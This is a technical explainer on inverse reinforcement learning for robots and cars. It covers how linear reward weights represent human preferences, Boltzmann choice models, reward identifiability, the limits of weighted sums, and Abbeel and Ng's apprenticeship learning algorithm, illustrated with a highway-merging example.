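# Reward weights in inverse reinforcement learning: representing human preferences for robot and vehicle control

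## Background: features, weights and learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to situations or actions, with higher numbers for better ones. In robotics and driving, it often gives a weight to each of several measurable features of the behaviour, such as speed or distance to an obstacle, to set how much that feature counts. Researchers use the weights as a compact model of what a person wants from a machine, and a planner or training algorithm then uses them to generate the machine's motion.

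In practice, people cannot supply the weights themselves. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe following distance and a reasonable speed, stays away from the curb and pedestrians, may slightly prefer the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A standard algorithm needs an exact weight for each of these considerations. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify those weights with confidence. The goal may be easy to state in English (they offered "personal happiness"), but an algorithm needs it as a function of where the cars are. Engineers therefore tended to adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

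People teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating, which is much easier than specifying how to drive. But copying the teacher's actions one by one has a weakness, because the traffic is different every time. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. If the robot copies actions, it may learn to turn right at one particular junction and have little to go on at a junction the expert never visited. If it instead infers what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can choose a sensible route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

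### States, trajectories and policies

A state describes the situation at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. For a car in traffic, it might include the positions and speeds of the car and the cars around it. An action is what the controller does in that state, such as braking. A trajectory ξ is a sequence of states and actions, such as one lane change or one arm motion. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

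Rewards add up along a trajectory. Many methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of the same reward now. If rewards are bounded, a γ below 1 also keeps the total finite when the task has no fixed end.

Two broad methods produce behaviour from a reward. Planning uses a model of how actions change the state to search for a sequence of actions with a high total reward. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error, and it can do so without being given a model in advance.

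### Features and weights

A feature φ is a number that can matter to a person and that a computer can read off a state or a trajectory. Abbeel and Ng suggest, for driving, whether the car has just collided with another and whether it is in the middle lane. They assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, w·φ(s), where w is the vector of reward weights. (Papers also write the weights as θ or ω.) Adding up the features over the states of a trajectory gives its feature counts Φ(ξ), and the reward of the whole trajectory, leaving discounting aside, is

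R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖΦₖ(ξ).

A policy's feature expectations μ(π) are the discounted feature totals it collects on average. Because the weights are constants, they factor out of the average, so the policy's expected discounted reward is w·μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations are therefore equally good under every w, and Abbeel and Ng built their learning algorithm on this fact.

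For example, a car at the end of a slip road can merge briskly (A), merge gently (B) or wait for a larger gap (W). Two features describe each option: progress and negative discomfort, so higher values are better for both. The illustrative feature counts are A = (3, −2), B = (1, −0.5) and W = (0, 0). With weights of 0.8 on progress and 0.2 on negative discomfort, the reward for the brisk merge is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.0. The table gives the remaining rewards.

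| Weights (progress, comfort) | A, brisk | B, gentle | W, wait | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = (0.8, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0 | A |
| w2 = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | A |
| w3 = (0.2, 0.8) | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | W |

If p is the progress weight and c is the comfort weight, the brisk merge has a higher reward than the gentle one when 3p − 2c > p − 0.5c, which simplifies to p > 0.75c. This ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights, so doubling both doesn't change it.

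None of the three weight vectors ranks the gentle merge first, even though it looks like a compromise. It beats waiting when p > 0.5c and beats the brisk merge when p < 0.75c, so it ranks first only when p is between 0.5c and 0.75c. For example, weights of (0.4, 0.6) give the gentle merge a reward of 0.1 and the other two options a reward of 0.

### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning computes behaviour from a given reward. In the merging example, somebody fixes w1 and the computation returns A. IRL instead looks for a reward that explains observed behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) formally defines the problem as finding the reward function that best accounts for a set of demonstrated trajectories, given a description of the states, the actions and their effects.

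Arora and Doshi use the example of a car merging onto a freeway. A designer could write a reward by hand that gives +1 to actions that bring the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 to actions that do the opposite. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each such omission requires another round of tuning. Recorded trajectories from real freeway ramps already reflect how drivers balance speed and safety. They add that a reward usually transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in how the environment responds can make a learned policy useless while the reward still describes the task.

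Suppose a driver always takes the option with the highest reward, and merges briskly. We can then infer only that p > 0.75c, which rules out w3 but leaves both w1 and w2 possible. A gentle merge would have been far more informative, because it would have placed p between 0.5c and 0.75c. Either observation narrows the driver's weights to a region of weight space but does not determine them exactly.

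This ambiguity has been part of the subject from the start. Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They saw that it could be used to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert or to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, optimises. They characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms, the last of which needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. Many reward functions fit a given policy, and they always include a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal, as Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Ng and Russell therefore chose, among the rewards that fit, one that separates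 the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives, which linear programming can compute efficiently.

### Imperfect choices and the Boltzmann model

People do not always pick the option with the highest reward. If the driver's true weights are w1 and the driver merges gently just once, through inattention perhaps, a learner that reads every choice as optimal will rule out the true weights for good. Most methods therefore assume that better options are more likely but not certain. The standard form of this assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

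P(ξ | w) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over all the options ξ′ on offer. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person chooses the higher reward.

With w1 and β = 1, the exponentials are e^2.0 ≈ 7.39 for A and e^0.7 ≈ 2.01 for B, so the driver picks the brisk merge with probability 7.39 / 9.40 ≈ 0.79. At β = 5 that probability exceeds 0.99. At β = 0 the two merges are equally likely, and as β grows without limit the choice approaches perfect rationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes these two extremes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for pairwise comparisons, is the two-option case with β fixed at 1.

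The probability of a choice also depends on the gap between the rewards. Under w2 the brisk merge's reward is higher by only 0.25, and the same driver chooses it with probability 0.56. The model predicts many errors when the rewards are close and few when they are far apart. The survey also mentions an alternative model in which the person is equally likely to err on every question, which seems less plausible for a choice between a smooth merge and a near-collision.

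*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula can cover many kinds of human input, provided that the researcher specifies the options the person was choosing from. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have produced, and the researcher has to assume what that set contains. Adding waiting as a third option, for example, lowers the probability of the brisk merge under w1 from 0.79 to 0.71. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to turn each observed choice into evidence about w, so if the driver never considered waiting, including it introduces an error into the inference about the weights.

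Jeon and colleagues derive this formula for a person who settles for a good enough choice. Of all the choice distributions whose average reward falls short of the best by a given amount, the formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which assumes the least beyond that shortfall. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts a different justification, in which a person starts out indifferent and can use only a limited amount of energy, set by β, to work out which action is best. The paper also lists uses of the model outside robotics, such as explaining how people bet and where they look in advertisements.

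However, there are serious objections to the model, one of which concerns near-duplicate options. The model fixes the odds between two options regardless of what else is available, which is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists this as a principle the model violates, but the formula obeys it exactly in its usual form, as a statement about odds, while people often do not. Adding a second brisk merge to the choice between A and B, identical to the first except for a trivial detail, raises the total probability of a brisk merge from 0.79 to 0.88, although the driver has no new reason to hurry.

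Another objection is that human errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* simulates people who overestimate their control over chance events, are averse to losses or chase immediate reward, and a single β cannot express any of these biases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for richer models of bounded rationality on such grounds, and notes that marketing research has long used random-utility models, in which a person maximises a randomly disturbed version of the utility. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a more modest change for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their outputs. The paper keeps the Boltzmann form but varies β, which is normally fixed, with the expected reliability of each answer.

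Choices alone do not determine β, because the formula contains β and w only as a product. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) with β = 2 predict exactly the same choices as weights of (1.6, 0.4) with β = 1, so a careful person with mild preferences cannot be distinguished from a careless one with strong preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning a task whose reward the researcher already knows. Without one, researchers can fix the scale of the weights by convention, for example by making them sum to one, but the resulting β is meaningful only relative to that scale.

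### What "preference" can mean

The literature uses the word "preference" for several things that are easy to confuse. In the narrowest sense, a preference is a single choice between two trajectories, as when a person watches two simulated merges and picks the gentle one. The question put to the person is called a comparison or, in many papers, a preference query, and the answer may be a mistake. In the calculation above, a driver with weights w1 and β = 1 gives the "wrong" answer about one time in five.

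"Preference" also refers to the lasting trade-off behind individual choices, such as the one that makes a person a brisk or gentle driver from one day to the next. Nobody can observe this trade-off directly, so economists and psychologists have long inferred it from what people choose, an approach called revealed preference. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) places IRL in that tradition, with the difference that work on eliciting preferences typically studies single decisions, while IRL deals with long sequences of them. The weight vector w is a model of this trade-off and can be inaccurate.

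In multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once, a "preference" is a vector of reward weights. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses the same construction for trucks. The policy takes the vector as an input, so a user can change the behaviour without retraining. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, condition a simulated humanoid's walk on a preference vector over energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The reward for walking in the right direction at the right speed has a fixed weight outside the vector, so the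 "preference" covers only style. The algorithm draws these vectors at random during training, so most of them don't represent any actual person's preferences.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines two of these senses in one data record. Each record holds two trajectory segments, a weight vector, and a verdict on which segment is better under those weights, with 0.5 for a tie or an unclear case. The same pair can receive opposite verdicts under different weights, as when the brisk merge beats the gentle one under w2 but loses to it under w3. Without the weight vectors, those two records would look like inconsistent judgments from one person.

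## What a weight vector can and cannot say about a preference

Writing a person's preference as a weight vector means assuming that the features cover what matters to the person, that reward adds up over time, that features trade off against each other at a constant rate, that the preference stays stable, and that the person's choices reveal it. Each assumption is reasonable in some tasks and false in others.

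The choice of features limits which preferences the weights can represent. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) learned weights from the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, which counted the miles on roads of each type, speed range and number of lanes, and the turns of each type. None of these features recorded whether a route passed a school, so if the drivers took a detour to avoid one at closing time, the algorithm could only attribute the detour to the roads and turns it involved.

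Adding up reward over time misrepresents a preference when one moment matters more than the total. Suppose a car passes a cyclist, and the feature is its distance from the cyclist in metres at four successive moments. A near-collision might give 4, 4, 0.2 and 4, which adds up to 12.2, while a steady pass at 3 metres adds up to 12. Any positive weight on the total favours the near-collision. The usual remedy is to compute the feature from the whole trajectory. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) does this with the minimum distance to the closest car. The reward can still be linear in such a feature, but a planner that builds a trajectory one state at a time has to keep track of the smallest distance so far.

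When features trade off at a constant rate, the tenth unit of discomfort lowers the reward as much as the first. Motion sickness is an exception, because a passenger may hardly notice swaying until it passes some level.

Ziebart and colleagues treated preferences as stable by assuming that one weight vector applied to every trip, whatever its destination, and they pooled the data from all drivers. Pooling can produce a preference that nobody has. A driver in the merging example might be in a hurry on half of all days, with weights w1 = (0.8, 0.2), and relaxed on the others, with w3 = (0.2, 0.8). Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this driver picks the brisk merge over the gentle one 79% of the time on hurried days and 31% on relaxed days, or about 55% overall. A driver with constant weights w2 = (0.5, 0.5) would pick it 56% of the time. Telling these two drivers apart would take a great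 many choices, and a car that planned with w2 would merge briskly every day.

A person's driving demonstrations may not show how that person wants to be driven. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people preferred an autonomous car that drove more timidly than they did.

### Weights as exchange rates

A single weight means little on its own, but the ratio of two weights gives the rate at which the person would give up one feature for the other. Under w1, one unit of discomfort cancels a quarter of a unit of progress, and under w3 it cancels four units. Ziebart and colleagues converted their learned weights to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, so that each type of turn and each mile of local road had an equivalent in seconds. Every road segment also added a fixed 1.4 seconds, which counts against routes made of many short roads.

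Changing a feature's unit changes its weight. If an engineer measures discomfort in a unit one tenth the size, the brisk merge's features change from (3, −2) to (3, −20), and the comfort weight has to fall from 0.2 to 0.02 to keep the reward at 2.0. The progress weight goes from four times the comfort weight to 40 times, although the driver has not changed. The size of a weight therefore does not measure importance. Even with sensible units, a feature that hardly varies between the available options will hardly affect the choice, even if its weight is large.

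According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), one advantage of weighted sums is that users can state their weights as percentages. But "80% progress" is meaningful only if the features share a scale. For this reason, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, rescaled every signal in their motor-racing data to between 0 and 1. A weight then describes how important it is to move from the lowest to the highest value in the data, so it depends on which data the researcher collected.

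Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales every reward equally, so the best behaviour stays the same, but the Boltzmann probabilities change. Doubling w1 to (1.6, 0.4) widens the gap between the brisk and the gentle merge from 1.3 to 2.6, and the probability of choosing the brisk one rises from 0.79 to 0.93. Doubling β would have the same effect, so researchers fix the scale of w by convention.

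Rescaling the weights to sum to one works when they are all non-negative, but it can fail when some are negative. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot among pedestrians the true weights 0.10, −0.20, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.25. These add up to zero, so no rescaling can make them sum to one. Fixing the length of the vector (its norm) works for any weights except all zeros.

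### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A fixed norm also rules out the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour. Plenty of other ambiguity remains, and the best-known source of it is potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can pick any function h of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s),

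where s′ is the next state, without changing which policies are optimal. The reason is that the added terms cancel along a trajectory. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the following step subtracts the same amount. Over a long trajectory only −h(s₀) is left, and no action can change the starting state s₀.

For example, let h be minus the distance to a motorway exit in kilometres, and leave out discounting. The car then earns an extra 1 for each kilometre it gets closer and loses 1 for each kilometre it moves away. Driving in a circle earns nothing extra, and all routes from the same start to the exit earn the same extra total. We therefore cannot tell from completed trips whether the driver values every kilometre of approach or only the arrival. Conversely, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any transformation other than shaping and positive rescaling may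 lead to suboptimal policies, unless one knows more about the environment.

Shaping is only part of the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward, even in unlimited amounts. A reward is partially identifiable when the data narrow it to a set of candidates but not to a single one. The table gives their main results for arbitrary reward functions, assuming β is known where people are noisy. It leaves out rewards for events that can never happen, which no data can reveal.

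| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect optimiser | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including scale and shaping |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy (Boltzmann) comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
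| Noisy (Boltzmann) comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

In the merging example, noisy comparisons determine more about the weights than error-free ones, because the frequency of errors depends on the size of the reward differences. A driver who never errs and merges briskly reveals only that p > 0.75c, where p is the progress weight and c the comfort weight. Now suppose a Boltzmann driver with β = 1 faces the same three options many times. The log-odds of merging briskly rather than waiting equal the difference in reward, 3p − 2c, and those of merging gently rather than waiting equal p − 0.5c. If the observed frequencies give log-odds of 2.0 and 0.7, the only solution is p = 0.8 and c = 0.2. This inference depends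 on people making errors exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, and Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not carry the same information.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. For computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, most of it is harmless, because all the candidates lead to the same behaviour. Using the reward in a new environment is riskier. Suppose that braking on an icy road leads to a skid one time in ten. The driver's behaviour depends on the average reward of braking, so a learned reward can overvalue the skid and undervalue the clean stop as long as the average is right. If new tyres change the chance of a skid, the two errors no longer cancel. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the dynamics differ, the average of such a learned reward can take any value in the new environment.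 Their result requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the state and the action.

Data from several environments reduce the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that, for experts who balance reward against randomness in their actions, demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found conditions under which two experts are enough, and showed that the reward is easier to identify when it is restricted to a few linearly independent features.

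A weight vector provides that restriction, because a weighted sum of five features usually cannot absorb an arbitrary potential the way a table of arbitrary rewards can. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, for an expert of the same kind and without safety constraints, the data determine the reward if no nonzero combination of the features amounts to shaping. The feature "kilometres closer to the exit" fails this condition. It has the same total on every completed trip, so its weight multiplies all the Boltzmann exponentials by the same factor, which cancels out.

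*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that these invisible directions in weight space are the same whatever the true weights are, so an engineer can look for them before knowing what the person wants. For the other directions, the squared error of the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error itself takes about four times as many demonstrations. This error counts each direction by how much it affects behaviour, so a weight that barely influences the demonstrations can still be far off. The result is purely theoretical, and the paper leaves the question of how it carries over to practice to empirical work.

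### Choosing among the rewards that fit

The feasible set is the set of rewards that fit the data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) says that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and plan as if it were the true one, without estimating how much could go wrong. The paper proposes choosing the option whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest.

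Suppose the only information available to a car is that its driver prefers the gentle merge to waiting. Then p > 0.5c, and if the weights sum to one, p can lie anywhere between 1/3 and 1. Merging briskly does worst at p = 1/3, where it falls short of the best option by 1/3. Merging gently and waiting both do worst at p = 1, where they fall short by 2 and 3. Perhaps surprisingly, the brisk merge is therefore the cautious choice. The figure of 1/3 is useful because it bounds the loss from not knowing the exact weights. If that loss is tolerable, the car doesn't need to ask the driver anything else.

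Planning for the worst case can be too conservative. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead look for the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible set. A policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function, so this policy is the best one for the average reward function, which is the centroid (the centre of mass) of the set.

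The feasible set is unbounded, so it is difficult to decide which reward functions to average over. A common choice gives equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that more of these functions favour some policies than others, so this choice amounts to a prior guess about what the expert will do. They instead limit how much total reward a state can lead to and how much one action can differ from another, which gives every policy the expert might demonstrate an equal share of the weight.

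With this choice, the centroid for a perfect expert gives a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 to every other action there. For an expert who also values randomness, the reward of an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. If the assumed model of the expert is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment is also optimal under the true reward.

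The benefit is less clear in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, then reversed the effect of the movement actions, so that the action for "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies mostly replayed the expert's actions, which is close to the copying that IRL was meant to improve on. At a junction the expert never visited, their algorithm for perfect experts gives every action the same reward, so the robot crossing a city could use the reward there only to find its way back to familiar streets. Lazzati and Metelli deliberately assume no structure in the reward. Features would add the structure needed to apply a preference for fast roads to new streets.

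Averaging over weight vectors instead makes the result depend on the units again. Suppose a driver who never errs merges briskly, so p > 0.75c. If the weights sum to one, p lies between 3/7 and 1, and the midpoint gives the weights (5/7, 2/7), a ratio of 2.5. If discomfort is measured in a unit one tenth the size and those weights are made to sum to one, the midpoint gives a ratio of 1.6 after conversion back to the original unit. The same observation now yields an "average" driver who cares considerably more about comfort.

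### A compromise that no weights select

Some preferences do not fit a weighted sum of features, however accurately the weights are known. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and comfort. Their rewards are 10w₁, 10w₂ and 4w₁ + 4w₂. The larger of 10w₁ and 10w₂ is at least their average, 5w₁ + 5w₂, which exceeds 4w₁ + 4w₂ for any non-negative weights that are not both zero. No such weights select (4, 4), yet many people would choose it. It is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The set of all Pareto-optimal options is the Pareto front, and weighted sums cannot select options on the parts of the front that bend inwards.

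This happens in ordinary robot planning. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) describes an indoor robot whose user wants the trade-off given by the path between the obstacles, but no weighted sum returns that path. Changing the weights gradually does not help either. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), the weighted sum jumped from one extreme of an inward-bending front to the other and skipped the balanced design, whose two costs are both about 0.56.

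One reply is that a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both features. This reply is correct for a person whose reward is linear. It also works when outcomes accumulate, as for a commuter who takes the fast route on some days and the scenic one on others and cares about the year as a whole. IRL itself relies on such averages. Ziebart and colleagues note that matching the feature counts of imperfect demonstrations requires mixtures of policies.

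But a good average is not enough when each outcome has to be acceptable by itself. Suppose a passenger needs a score of at least 3 on both speed and comfort. They would always be satisfied with (4, 4). The coin flip averages (5, 5) but would never satisfy them, because each of its outcomes scores below 3 on either speed or comfort. The average is also not enough for a single important journey, or when two passengers would each get a different outcome of the coin flip.

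Adding a third feature can fix the linear model. If that feature is the smaller of the two scores, its values for the three options are 0, 0 and 4. Weights of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) then give rewards of 2, 2 and 4, so the compromise has the highest reward. It also beats the coin flip, whose average reward is still 2. However, someone has to think of the right feature beforehand.

Another fix keeps the two features but combines them differently. The weighted maximum, also called Chebyshev scalarization, measures how far an option falls short of an ideal point on each feature and multiplies each shortfall by that feature's weight. The largest result is the option's score, and the lowest score wins. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights of 1, the extremes score 10 and the compromise scores 6, so the compromise wins. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*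 (2023) notes that this method has had little attention in robot motion planning, whereas weighted sums are standard for modelling what users want from a robot. One obstacle is the amount of computation required, which the 2026 work on the indoor robot aims to reduce.

Strict priorities are even harder to represent with weights. Someone may want the safest path and let travel time decide only between equally safe ones. With finite weights, a large enough saving in time always outweighs a small loss of safety. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) shows that in continuous motion planning no method of combining the objectives into a single score can recover such an ordering.

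### Thresholds, rules and attitudes to risk

If nobody can say in advance how the features combine, one option is to learn the shape of the reward as well. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the version in common use assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. Bıyık and colleagues compared it with a linear reward in a variant of mini-golf. Ten people each gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9, then answered comparison questions about a robot arm's shots. The only features were the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward can only rise or fall steadily with each feature, so its best shot is always at the edge of the range and it can never single out a target in the middle.

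After 15 questions per method, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of each person's further answers on average, and the linear model predicted 62%. People rated the Gaussian process's final shots 6.9 out of 9 and the linear model's 3.4. The study was small, and its two features put the linear model at a disadvantage. Bıyık and colleagues say that a linear reward could have represented the scores if it had used the distance to each target. In simulations with a truly linear reward, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process could reach the same performance. Gaussian processes also require a lot of computation when there are many features, and they don't produce a short list of trade-offs that an engineer can read.

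Rules need a different form, such as signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on a trajectory over time (for example, "always stay at least 1 metre from the cyclist"). It gives each trajectory a margin, positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it does not. For "always", the margin is taken at the worst moment, so the near-collision at 0.2 metres scores −0.8 and the steady pass at 3 metres scores 2. Karagulle and colleagues use a weighted version, which multiplies the margins of different requirements and moments by positive weights and combines them with minimums and maximums instead of sums. A positive weight cannot make a negative margin positive, so a trajectory that breaks the rules never outranks one that keeps them, whatever weights the algorithm learns and even if the person's answers favoured the unsafe trajectory.

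They tested this on a simulated robot that had to visit either of two regions and then a third while avoiding an unsafe area. With only five pairs of trajectories as data, reversing a single answer changed the learned path. They also learned weights for ranking Formula 1 drivers from three earlier races at Monza and tested them on the 2025 race. Among the cars that finished, the learned weights put 81.7% of pairs in the right order, no better than the 82.5% average of a random search over weights. With retired cars and non-starters included, the learned weights got 85.3% right and the random search averaged 78.8%. Removing the lap-time requirement from the formula lowered the 85.3% to 64.7%. So the approach depends heavily on an expert writing the right requirements, and the safety guarantee covers only what the expert has written down.

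The standard assumption about choices under risk is expected utility, which multiplies the reward of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, losses count for more than gains of the same size, and people overweight rare events. In one setting that Tung and colleagues use, with figures taken from experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Tung and colleagues' formula for probabilities, with the value 0.61 from the same setting, treats a 1% chance as if it were about 8%.

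A learner that assumes expected utility can account for distorted probabilities only by changing the reward weights. If a person avoids manoeuvres with a 1% risk of collision as though the risk were 8%, the learner gives collisions about eight times the weight they have for that person. The error carries over to other situations. The same formula treats a 50% risk as about 45%, so the inflated weight would make the robot far too cautious at that risk.

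Tung and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on simulated robot navigation among pedestrians, with 50 simulated outcomes for each action. When the simulated users followed prospect theory, the learner that estimated their attitude to risk along with the weights chose better actions in new scenes. When the users followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better, because the other used some of its data to estimate risk attitudes that the users did not have. The prospect-theory model still gives each outcome a reward w·φ before adjusting for risk, so it cannot represent the thresholds and compromises that a linear reward misses. The tests have not yet included human users.

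## Finding one set of weights from demonstrations

A linear reward cannot express every preference, but it makes learning from demonstrations much simpler. A policy's value, meaning its expected discounted reward, is w·μ(π), so it depends only on a handful of averages, the feature expectations μ(π). Write μ(E) for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose another policy's are within a distance ε of them. For any weights of length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

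|w·μ(π) − w·μ(E)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for all such weights at once, so a learner that matches the expert's features performs about as well as the expert, even without identifying the expert's weights. The cap on the length of w only fixes the scale.

In the merging example, suppose a driver merges briskly on six trips out of ten, gently on three, and waits on one. The driver's average features are (2.1, −1.35). A car that merges briskly 69% of the time and otherwise waits averages (2.07, −1.38), about 0.04 from the driver's average. If the true weights are (0.8, 0.2), the driver's average reward is 1.41 and the car's is 1.38. But the car never merges gently, so two policies can have nearly the same average features and still behave differently.

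### The apprenticeship learning algorithm

Abbeel and Ng find a matching policy by alternating between guessing weights and working out the behaviour those weights produce:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

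Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It is the same problem that a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points as widely as possible, so it needs a quadratic programming solver.

The projection variant does not use the solver. It tracks one point, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far, and sets the next weights to the expert's feature expectations minus that point. It then finds the best policy for those weights, draws a line from the current point to that policy's feature expectations, and moves to the point on the line closest to the expert's feature expectations.

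For the driver above, suppose the search starts with a car that always waits, at (0, 0). The first weights are the difference between the driver's features and the car's, (2.1, −1.35). The comfort weight is negative, so this reward favors discomfort, and the brisk merge scores highest. The closest point to the driver on the line from (0, 0) to (3, −2) is 9/13 of the way along, which corresponds to a car that merges briskly 69% of the time and waits otherwise. The next weights are proportional to (0.4, 0.6), and the gentle merge scores highest under them. The comfort weight therefore changes sign from one step to the next, even though the mixture found with the first weights is already within about 0.04 of the driver's features.

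The algorithm returns a list of policies. Whatever the expert's weights are, at least one policy on the list has a value no more than ε below the expert's. A designer can pick a policy by inspecting at most k + 1 of them, where k is the number of features. Alternatively, the car can choose a policy at random at the start of each trajectory, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the expert's.

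Abbeel and Ng proved that both variants stop after a number of iterations that grows at most in proportion to

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)),

if each feature lies between 0 and 1. They also bounded the number of demonstrations. To perform within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

Neither bound depends on the number of states, but the second requires about 19,000 demonstrations for 15 features, an error of 10% of the largest possible total reward, and 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer can be enough in practice. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while a learner that copied the expert's actions needed many more. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the resulting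 loss in performance grows at most in proportion to the linear approximation's largest error in any state.

### Five driving styles

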